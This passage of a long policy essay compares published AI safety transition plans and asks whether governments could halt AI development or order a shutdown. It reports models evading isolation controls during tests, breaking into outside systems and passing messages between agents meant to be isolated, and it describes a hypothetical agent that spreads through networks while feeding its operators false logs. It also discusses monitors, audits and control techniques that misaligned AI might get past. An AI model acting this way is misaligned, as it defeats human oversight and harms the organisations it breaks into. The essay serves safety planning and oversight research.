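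The choice of Plan B is also a little odd given Lifland's own figures. It beats C+ by only 5 points on avoiding takeover, and the two tie at 25% for a great future. Plan B also carries a high risk of war. AI 2040 expresses "complicated feelings" about it and warns that governments could easily turn it into sabotage without the slowdown. The two plans may differ less in practice, because a government following C+ could also slow China with stricter export controls.

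C+ might make a better fallback. It doesn't require China's agreement, and it could lead back to Plan A. By the July interview, Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

In August the group proposed some rules that could do this. One was a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A second would reserve perhaps 70% of compute for serving customers and 25% for transparent safety work. A third would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, and a fourth would have outside assessors enforce a limit on risk. The group admits that these ideas are less polished than Plan A.

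They may also gain less time than they seem to. Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group modeled this on generous assumptions, with the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, which would barely count as C+.

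### What a leading company could do alone

If governments do nothing useful, the remaining fallback is the leading company's own behavior. AI 2040 has a supplement on this, an alignment roadmap by Greenblatt and Larsen, who call it a very rough draft. It assumes a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, whose leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months. Even under these assumptions, Greenblatt and Larsen say misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome.

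The company's main decision is when to use its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend that it keep scaling up until it has Min-H AI, the least capable AI that could take over AI development and safety research if it were aligned. The company would then stop increasing general capability and use most of its lead to make those AIs trustworthy. It would keep some in reserve, because the AIs will need time to work safely after the handoff.

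Pausing earlier would be safer in one respect, since weaker AIs are easier to control. But more capable AIs do more safety research per month, and a company with a short lead can pause for only a few months. The recommendation therefore relies on control techniques, which are ways of getting useful work from AIs that may be misaligned without letting them cause a disaster. If those techniques stop working before Min-H, the company may have to pause sooner. It may also pause earlier if it has an unusually large lead, or if its rivals advance mainly by stealing its models, in which case it loses very little by slowing down.

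By default, the pause ends with handoff. The roadmap also covers what to do if handoff looks too dangerous, which is the closest thing in AI 2040 to a fallback for a company.

One option, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation", is for the company to stop scaling and let its competitors overtake it. The company could then put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whoever does go ahead. Giving up its lead would also make its warning to governments believable. Competitors might not use the research, though a company could easily exaggerate that problem to excuse staying in the race. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives are very unlikely to agree to be overtaken, although people may later see it as the obviously right choice.

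Another option is whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain run on a computer. Emulated people could work at the speed of AIs, so humans would not have to trust AIs with judgments that are hard to check. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years of work by powerful AIs, with funding that could reach trillions of dollars. A company with a lead of at most a year would not have enough time. The roadmap describes achieving emulation as very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

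A company that takes one of these other exits might scale past Min-H, as far as Max-C, the roadmap's term for the most capable AI that control techniques can still contain. AIs at that level might help a government gain a military advantage and more time, though this looks more like Plan B than something a company could do by itself.

The most promising part of Plan C may be that it could lead back to a better plan. Throughout, the company would use its AIs to develop verification technology and demonstrate the risks to governments, making a switch to Plan A or B more likely. If that worked, a few months of Plan C could turn into several years of a safer plan.

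Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to follow their advice. They think companies will scale past the thresholds too quickly and probably never decide to hand off; people will simply become too slow to follow what the AIs are doing.

### How the fallbacks do on the five tests

Lifland's sequence includes a failure condition, but the condition is vague. Lifland doesn't specify how many months of talks would be enough, or what would show that the Chinese leadership was determined to race rather than bargaining hard. Two officials reading the same intelligence could disagree about whether the condition had been met. Lifland also doesn't say who would decide, though presumably the president would.

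Only some of the capabilities needed for Plan B exist. AI 2040 assumes in a footnote that militaries will prepare offensive options under any plan, so some means of sabotage would probably be available. Developing AI "as slowly as possible without losing to China" also requires a good estimate of how far behind China is, which could be hard to get once talks had broken down. The authors ran tabletop exercises while working on Plan A, but nobody seems to have rehearsed the switch from negotiation to Plan B. Lifland does welcome Anthropic's trial of a 14-day waiting period, partly as practice.

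The roadmap has a better trigger, because Min-H is a level of capability that a company could try to measure, though doing so would be difficult. An AI counts as Min-H if it could do the necessary work with further training and alignment, so evaluators would have to judge what it might do as well as what it does now. The company's leaders would decide when to stop, and they have the strongest reasons to conclude that the threshold is still some way off. Unlike emulation, letting competitors overtake needs no new technology.

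Plan A's indefinite pause is the best fallback. It covers the case where alignment remains unsolved, and it would be triggered if regulators weren't satisfied that further scaling is safe. Each country's regulators would decide for its own companies, using a verification system already in operation. They would also have had practice by 2035, because the deal begins with a pause in training. But this fallback is available only once Plan A has been adopted, which the authors think is unlikely.

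Most of the fallbacks also depend on political will, as Plan A does. If a president won't slow American companies because voters don't care or donors object, Plan A, Plan S, C+ and the slow part of Plan B all fail. Plan C needs only a willing company, not a willing president. Such a company could exist even if the government isn't interested, but it would face the same competitive pressure that made the president reluctant.

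### Critics who would rather stop

Some people who agree with AI 2040 about the danger think Plan A is already too risky. The main reason, which Nate Soares gives in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, is that humans working with AIs on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. If so, the more capable AIs that Plan A allows would add danger without doing the research meant to justify building them.

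Lifland's case for Plan A over Plan S depends on how long a deal would last. Lifland estimates a roughly 35 to 40% chance that a deal would dissolve or be badly impaired within five years. If the deal collapsed after three years of Plan A, the world would at least have three years of alignment research by increasingly capable AIs. Three years of Plan S would produce much less of this research before the race started again.

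Supporters of Plan S reply that its rule is much easier to follow. Under Plan S, nobody trains a new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators have to judge which training runs are safe, across dozens of companies and for years, and one bad approval could be fatal. Lifland accepts that such a mistake is more likely under Plan A. The two sides mostly disagree about whether a collapsed deal or a bad approval is the greater danger, and about how much AIs can contribute to alignment.

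Commenters under the launch post suggested alternatives. One would tightly limit the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another fears that researchers will publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and would restrict what they can publish, which is nearly the opposite of Plan A's total research transparency. An AI 2040 author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, but was open to them if the political will appeared.

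The authors' views are close to those of these critics. One of them wrote in the AI Futures Project thread that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The two plans begin in much the same way, with governments locating the world's AI chips and stopping large training runs. A government could take those steps first and choose between the plans once it knew more about how well the deal was holding and how hard alignment was. These are probably the easiest two lettered plans to switch between.

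### Critics who doubt the premises

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the scenario so implausible that it is hard to know where to begin. He thinks people are deeply divided over whether superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee, but says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, because it would mean accepting the plan's drawbacks to guard against a threat that wasn't coming.

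James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, objects to the economics, especially growth of about 50% in a single year. Part of the case for continuing to develop AI during a slowdown is that the proceeds would help keep people supporting the deal. If growth were much lower, Plan A would lose some of that advantage over Plan S.

Others accept the premises but doubt that enough can go right. Marius Hobbhahn first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely events, but later attributed this to the difficulty of the problem and called it a good plan. Tyler John had the same first reaction and still wants "more nimble plans". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, suggests using the plan as a minimum standard for judging other proposals, even if nobody adopts it. When a politician promises a ban on data centers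 or a job retraining program, voters can ask where that leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A's.

None of AI 2040's lettered plans covers a world in which AI progress slows down by itself. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that AI 2040 gives too little space to what Plan A or Plan S should do if AIs' improvement of AI stalls. When 80,000 Hours asked about people who expect superhuman AI much later, Kokotajlo argued that the trends are against them and that predictions that progress will hit a wall have a terrible record. He may well be right, but it would be fairly easy to add a fallback in case he isn't, such as a date after which the restrictions lapse unless agreed measures of progress are still rising.

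Faster progress than the scenario assumes would be a more dangerous surprise. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the president in the story has chosen a plan. Lifland's call to pause as soon as possible fits that forecast better than a deal in 2029 does.

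## What do other published plans provide for their own failure?

A transition plan can fail technically, because its safety methods don't work or nobody can tell whether they do. It can also fail politically, because the people who need to act don't, or because an agreement between them breaks down. AI 2040 provides for both kinds of failure, though only sketchily. Most other published plans concentrate on one. Those from AI companies mainly cover technical failure, while those addressed to governments mainly cover political failure.

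### The companies

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares the audits in the company's audit-and-retrain procedure to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. No single audit has to be reliable, as long as it would be very hard to fool half a dozen fairly independent ones at once. Monitoring continues after release, and if staff see a serious warning sign, they go back to look for the cause.

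*Putting up Bumpers* says that if repeated failures led Anthropic to change plans, the company would also try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. Governments would find it hard to ignore a leading developer's account of why it couldn't align its own model. But the paper doesn't describe the new plan or say how many failures would prompt the change.

The number of failed attempts before a model passes its audits affects how much confidence the pass justifies. As an invented example, suppose there are two equally likely worlds. Each attempt at training has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model in the easy world and a 10% chance in the hard one. The audits always pass an aligned model and catch a misaligned one 90% of the time. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 19% chance of being misaligned. A model that passes on the sixth attempt, after five failures, has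 a 42% chance, even though the audits are equally accurate. This is because five failures in a row are about 19 times as likely in the hard world.

In practice, the result would be worse, because the audits wouldn't stay at 90%. Each retry favors models that get past the audits in use. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of every audit could plausibly retry thousands of times without making them much less effective. With only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of retries could be too many. A developer could count its good audits and set a limit on retries before training starts.

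Warning signs are also open to interpretation. Anthropic would react to one if it led well-informed experts to think that a model was less well aligned than expected, or had a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. It would decide how many risks to investigate, and how deeply, based partly on whether other developers were taking much greater risks. This is understandable, but it would make Anthropic less responsive to warning signs during a race, when mistakes are more likely.

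Anthropic also designed the loop only for early AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning here systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Systems that reason much better than people might get past the audits in ways no human tester would think of. Anthropic expects early AGI systems to be doing much of the safety research by then. Its plan for when AI outgrows the bumpers therefore relies on AIs that passed them, which could include a misaligned model that went undetected on the sixth attempt.

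Retrying also takes time. Anthropic acknowledges that if alignment turns out to be slow and expensive, the approach works only if competitors and regulators give developers as much time as they need. The procedure has no fallback if this political condition doesn't hold.

Google DeepMind's April 2025 approach runs two lines of defense at the same time, without switching from one to the other. The first is robust training and amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge an AI's work. The second includes monitoring and limits on what the model can access.

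Google DeepMind's approach has no third line of defense if the first two fail. It also leaves goal drift (a model's aims changing over time) and the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. It may be unfair to judge the approach as a complete plan, since the company meant it as a starting point for conversation, not step-by-step instructions, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, also told Axios that regulation has to be part of society's response, so the company is relying on others for the political side.

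OpenAI has had more occasion to use its provisions. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that the models used an internal service for fetching software as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

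OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest planned model for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources toward safety. The reasons were the escape and, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

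Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs such safeguards even during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

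OpenAI's framework is unusually clear about who may trigger a fallback, though the managers who can reject a recommendation also have to keep up with competitors. The conditions for triggering one are less settled. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the threshold, and that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it uses.

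OpenAI has also built a way to stop its models. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model is running and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself breaks down.

People are now the slow part of stopping a misbehaving agent. On September 20, an agent on a training task found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. Control Room can shorten only the last step, after someone has decided to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it found the cause and added blocks in two independent layers.

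OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's whole safety system. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI will halt training or withhold the model. The four layers of protection are alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. During research the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm. After release, when isolation is no longer possible, it relies more on alignment.

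A planned addition would tighten the rule for training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on the framework.

In all these cases OpenAI stops, repairs the fault and resumes. This is a fallback for a broken safeguard, and the company has used it. It is less useful if repairs keep failing, because a company that can bear an 11-day pause might not accept a year-long one. OpenAI hasn't committed to a course of action for that case.

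OpenAI's provision for political failure is newer and much vaguer. On November 30, its *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarized the idea, AI developers would agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. A developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, but under a shared rule it knows what they have to do.

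The first of OpenAI's proposed shared safety checks would concern how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass. An agreement would also have to settle who reviews that evidence and who can require a pause. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. If other developers and governments decline, OpenAI will have only its own framework and will still face the competitive pressure that led it to ask for a shared one.

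### Plans addressed to governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt, but its Technical Governance Team doesn't assume the world will choose one. The team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI.

In the team's favored scenario, countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development, and eventually use it to halt work on frontier systems. In the second scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", which resembles the present, private companies lead with little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. The team rates the risks as follows.

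| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the team's judgments, and someone who thought alignment was easier would fill in the first column differently. The team favors a halt, but it acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to implement and is "not a complete strategy".

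The agenda discusses at length how the world could move between scenarios, mostly toward a halt. A US project would need some way to recognize that its own strategy had become too dangerous. Countries that were threatening sabotage might move to a verified agreement if they could make credible promises not to attack, or find a way to share the benefits of AI. From Light-Touch, the United States could move to either an Off Switch or a national project. The team considers every scenario except the halt unacceptably dangerous, so it treats the others as situations the world might find itself in and need to leave, rather than as fallbacks in the usual sense.

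However, the directions are mostly questions. The agenda contains about 400, including what emergency response plan would suit AI projects and governments. The halt would end when the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which the team thinks could take decades. The condition is sensible, but two countries could easily disagree about whether the field had met it. The agenda's summary offers several routes into a halt but none for a world in which a halt has just collapsed.

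The team has also drafted an international agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. The draft acknowledges that new ways of developing AI could make those limits less effective, and that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, also begins with prohibition. Countries would first adopt laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states, and only after that develop transformative AI under human control. The second phase guards against political failure, but only as a shaping action, which makes a collapse less likely but doesn't prepare anyone for one.

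*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, needs much less cooperation. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which a country that tries to use AI to dominate the others can expect them to sabotage its projects. The threat alone might be enough. If it isn't, the fallback is to carry out the sabotage, so the plan relies on the same capability for both deterrence and its fallback.

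MIRI's team, whose Threat of Sabotage scenario closely resembles this, doubts that the arrangement would be stable. It works only if countries can see what their rivals are building and interfere with it. Security at the leading projects would therefore have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to get in. That range is narrow, and companies that improve their security, as other plans urge, could exceed it. The team also rates the risk of war as high because there is no obvious next step if sabotage leads to retaliation.

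A halt and a threat of sabotage are imperfect backups for each other. Only the halt needs cooperation, but both could fail from a common cause, a problem engineers also find in standby equipment. Both are much easier while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, because data centers on that scale are hard to hide. If developers learned to train dangerous systems on far less hardware, inspectors and saboteurs would lose sight of them at about the same time.

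RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that no country expects to gain much from attacking. The strategy does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. It is inspired by the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

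AGI Rideout is almost entirely a hedge against conflict between states. It requires no treaty or agreed forecast, so it comes closest of these plans to the robust strategies that RAND's decision theorists recommend. But RAND's summary doesn't mention AI systems taking control from everyone, and the strategy gives nobody more time to prevent that because it doesn't slow AI development. Governments could adopt it alongside a plan for alignment, but not as a replacement for one.

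### Plans for when hardly anyone will help

Other plans start from political failure. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, wrote one in early 2025. It is for a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. Hobbhahn assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in alignment and nobody would stop racing. The plan's modest main goal was that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research shouldn't be secretly working against its developers.

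Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. While that text remains readable and reflects the real reasons for what a model does, Hobbhahn would rely mainly on monitoring it, with control techniques that don't need readable reasoning as the second line of defense. If the text stopped being readable, the two would change places. This switch in the plan is unusually clean because the fallback doesn't depend on readable reasoning and the company would already have it running.

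It is hard to tell when to switch, because a model's written reasoning can stay readable after it has stopped reflecting the model's real reasons. When a commenter raised this, Hobbhahn agreed that common sense wasn't enough and suggested experiments, such as changing the logic of the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes too. Companies have since started to measure something similar. OpenAI, for example, evaluates how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release. Such measurements could be used to trigger a switch, but nobody has agreed on a threshold.

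Hobbhahn first presented the core measures as essential, meaning that leaving out any of them would very likely lead to catastrophe. Another commenter objected that some, such as very strong security, only reduce the risk, and Hobbhahn largely agreed. This makes the plan a better hedge than it first appeared, because measures that each reduce risk are still worth having when others fail, whereas a company that failed at one essential measure might as well abandon the rest.

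Hobbhahn's plan leaves out most of what might get governments involved. One reader pointed out that this follows from its assumption that they won't act in time, and sketched a companion plan that would rely mainly on government oversight. Hobbhahn welcomed the idea. A company that prepared only for government inaction could be badly placed to help if a serious incident suddenly changed politicians' minds.

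In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research assumes even less support. He distinguishes four levels of caution that an AI company might show. The most cautious developer won't proceed without a strong argument that its AIs are safe, with perhaps less than a 1% chance of their escaping in the first year. The next two are a reasonable developer and then an unreasonable one, both in a great hurry. The least cautious developer is in a war for survival and considers losing to the enemy as bad as losing to its AIs.

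Shlegeris's plan is for an unreasonable developer in a hurry, where ten employees take misalignment seriously and have perhaps 3% of the company's compute. They can collect evidence of danger, install safety measures and do alignment research, but everything they do must use few resources and not slow down their colleagues, who will remove whatever does. Shlegeris wants outside researchers to start developing safety techniques that fit these limits now, so that the ten could adopt them later.

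What else people should do depends on how close the competition is. If the careless company is clearly ahead, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research it can adopt, rather than on the risks from their own models. If several careless companies are level, the ten should try to stop their own company from causing a catastrophe and leave publishable research to people elsewhere.

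Some replies to Shlegeris were skeptical. One commenter thought almost every useful measure would make someone's work harder, but allowed an exception for reviewing records of the company's internal AI use after the fact. This commenter also guessed that ten ordinary safety researchers would get about 0.3% of the compute, a tenth of the original figure. Another thought the company might keep its teams separate, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move the important work to a small secret group.

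These objections are plausible, and the plan makes no provision for a company that turns against the ten people. Having some of them might still be worthwhile. Shlegeris thinks they could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful about it, and most plans that require more than ten people make no provision for a company that won't supply them.

### Does a company need a plan for superintelligence?

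Google DeepMind's decision to leave superintelligence for later is part of a long-running dispute. In 2022, people at MIRI challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to write down and announce their alignment plans, with branches for questions the companies expected to settle later. They wanted these plans because writing one forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, though they didn't think events would follow any such plan. Hobbhahn later asked companies to publish such plans without the secret parts, so that governments and academics could find the mistakes.

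Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, doesn't think it makes sense to have the kind of plan these critics want. (Shah stressed in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the opinions were personal.) Shah's alternative is to forecast capabilities and risks, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. The team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. In Shah's experience, roadmaps suit research projects of up to about ten person-years, but not large, complex ones. People don't usually advise startups, which are also trying something new, to work from a roadmap either.

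One critic was willing to bet at ten to one that projects like the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had early roadmaps, at least in the sense of a list of core problems and some possible solutions. Shah replied that, by that standard, Google DeepMind's paper is a roadmap too. Their disagreement is partly about what counts as a plan. But the critic also thought that a company with no plan for misaligned superintelligence should say so loudly to the public and to its own leaders. There seems to be no good reason not to, since executives who assume that their staff have a plan will be more willing to race.

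The two sides also disagree about how far ahead developers need to plan. Critics often warn that developers get only one try at aligning a dangerous system. Shah accepts that methods that work on AIs that can't take over will at some point have to work on AIs that can, but thinks the gap between those two kinds of AI is much smaller than the gap between a current model and superintelligence. A company could therefore, in Shah's view, cross the smaller gap without already knowing how to handle every more capable system that comes later.

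Many people believe that every company's real plan for the later research is to have AIs solve alignment. Shah rejects this description of Google DeepMind, and compares using AIs for research to hiring staff, who get more done but whose work you still have to check. Kokotajlo replied that it would be more like hiring ten thousand copies of a new employee, all thinking 50 times as fast as everyone else, with some of them working in the department that chooses the next hires. Another critic argued that if AIs aren't going to take over the research, then either today's methods must keep working all the way to superintelligence or people must keep up with research that AIs are accelerating, and neither is a safe assumption.

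Shah is probably right that nobody can write a useful step-by-step plan for aligning systems this far from today's. But a company that plans as it goes needs a rule for stopping even more. Repeated forecasting works only while the company finds answers to the dangers before they arrive. Even without a roadmap to superintelligence, a company could decide now what it will do if it reaches a new level of capability and still has no answer to a risk it has forecast.

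### The plans on the five tests

The next table applies the five tests for a fallback to these plans and to the two main provisions in AI 2040. "Silent" means the plan doesn't address the test. The tests assess whether people could use a fallback, not whether it covers the failures that matter most, so OpenAI scores well for a procedure that deals mainly with faults it can repair.

| Plan | Hedges against | Failure named? | Trigger? | Who decides? | Capability ready? | Rehearsed? |
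|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: bumpers | Technical failure | Yes: repeated failure to align a model | Partly: failing "in consistent ways", with no number | Partly: experts judge warning signs, but nobody in particular changes the plan | Partly: audits exist, the new plan doesn't | Partly: staff have retrained a model after a warning sign, but not changed plans |
| Google DeepMind: two lines of defense | Technical failure | Yes: the model is misaligned despite its training | Not needed: both lines run together | Silent on who acts if both lines fail | Partly: monitoring and access limits exist, a third line doesn't | No switch to rehearse |
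| OpenAI: reviews and pauses | Mostly technical failure | Yes: a safeguard breaks or the evidence falls short | Yes: capability thresholds and monitoring alerts, though the thresholds are under revision | Yes: management, with an advisory group and board oversight | Yes: Control Room stops output within 35 seconds | Yes: real pauses in August and September 2026 |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*: halt | Both | Yes: AI development becomes too dangerous to continue | Partly: "if and when there is political will" | Partly: governments acting together | No: countries would have to build the Off Switch | No: the emergency plan is still a research question |
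| *Superintelligence Strategy*: sabotage | Political failure | Yes: a rival tries to dominate through AI | Partly: governments must judge when a project goes too far | Yes: each rival government | Partly: likely while training needs huge data centers | Silent |
| Frelinger and Mueller: AGI Rideout (summary) | Political failure | Yes: the race leads to conflict | Not needed: the measures apply throughout | Partly: the United States | Partly: some capabilities remain to be developed | Silent |
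| Hobbhahn: short timelines | Both | Yes: a model's written reasoning stops being readable | Partly: tests are possible, but no level is set | Partly: the company | Partly: both methods exist but need much more work | Silent |
| Shlegeris: ten people | Political failure | Yes: the company doesn't take misalignment seriously | Silent | Partly: ten employees, who can't stop anything | Partly: researchers are developing cheap techniques | Silent |
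| AI 2040: pause within Plan A | Technical failure | Yes: alignment remains unsolved | Yes: regulators aren't satisfied that scaling is safe | Yes: each country's regulators | Only once a deal is in force | Yes, within the story: the deal opens with a pause |
| AI 2040: Plan B after failed talks | Political failure | Yes: talks fail and China is set on racing | Partly: no deadline and no test of China's intentions | Silent, though presumably the president | Partly: some means of sabotage | Silent |

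## Which emergency capabilities must exist beforehand, and do they?

A company can stop its own training run in minutes. A government that wants to stop everyone's training runs has to know where the chips are, have the legal power to act, and employ people who can check that the chips are off. If those arrangements take a year to make and an emergency comes with three months' warning, they must already be in place.

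Four reserve capabilities recur in transition plans and crisis exercises: a way to halt AI training across borders, a legal power to order a shutdown, a system for responding to uncontrolled AI, and backups for essential services. No country appears to have a complete version of any of them.

### Halting training across borders

With MIRI's Off Switch, governments could monitor AI projects, judge how dangerous they are and enforce limits on them. Inspectors would need to track advanced chips and verify what data centers are doing with them. Much of the verification technology didn't exist when the AI Futures Project was drafting AI 2040, so the story includes a crash program to develop it. Even in the story, the two governments need a year to verify each other's compute, and real governments would have to negotiate first.

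*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes building the Off Switch from using it. People who expect alignment to go well could still want the option, partly because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. Probably the best argument for the Off Switch as a hedge is that building it commits nobody to a halt. But building it still has consequences, because a country that tells its rivals where its chips are also gives them a list of targets, and it can't take that information back.

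So far the Off Switch consists mostly of draft agreements and research questions, such as how much compute dangerous training will need and what governments would have to watch once a halt began. It would also do little about a model that has already escaped. Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites that could run one are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see.

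### Ordering a shutdown

The US government has already shut down two frontier models, more or less by accident. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it turned the models off for everyone. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government let a few vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

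The shutdown was fast because export control law already existed and Anthropic obeyed the order. Nobody had used that law to restrict access to a frontier model before, and Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court, so the limits of the power are still unknown. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible. The larger complaint, summarized in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) adds that the government has no trusted process for evaluating models and no proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. The government meant the order to stop cyberattackers, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that it hurt defenders.

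The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would put the power on a firmer footing. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of compute. They would have to maintain the ability to stop the system from running and to cut off its users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to act after any of these incidents:

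- An AI interferes with an instruction to shut it down.
- It hides its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.
- Its unintended behavior kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also reports that defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the rules. In August, the bill was still waiting for a vote and the federal process for reviewing frontier models before release was voluntary, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

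The bill doesn't count incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might exclude one that has already occurred, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. A lawyer could argue that the bill still covers this incident, because it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. It would be better to settle this question before an emergency.

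A smaller operator could also fall outside the bill. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The agent spreads into the networks of hospitals and utilities while feeding the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the firm probably earns too little for the bill to cover it.

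Officials in that position might try to cut the power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could do so both quickly and lawfully. Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, after detecting the problem, revoking the agent's credentials, shutting down the model, closing the facility and cutting its network connections. Every step can fail. A data center's operator might refuse to act without a court order, and officials would have to reach many private companies to block every network path. Cutting the power may not work either. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues say current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

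Members of Britain's House of Lords asked for a power of this kind (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use or develop it, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). That argument is reasonable for models abroad but weak for an agent running in a British data center.

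### Responding to AI that nobody controls

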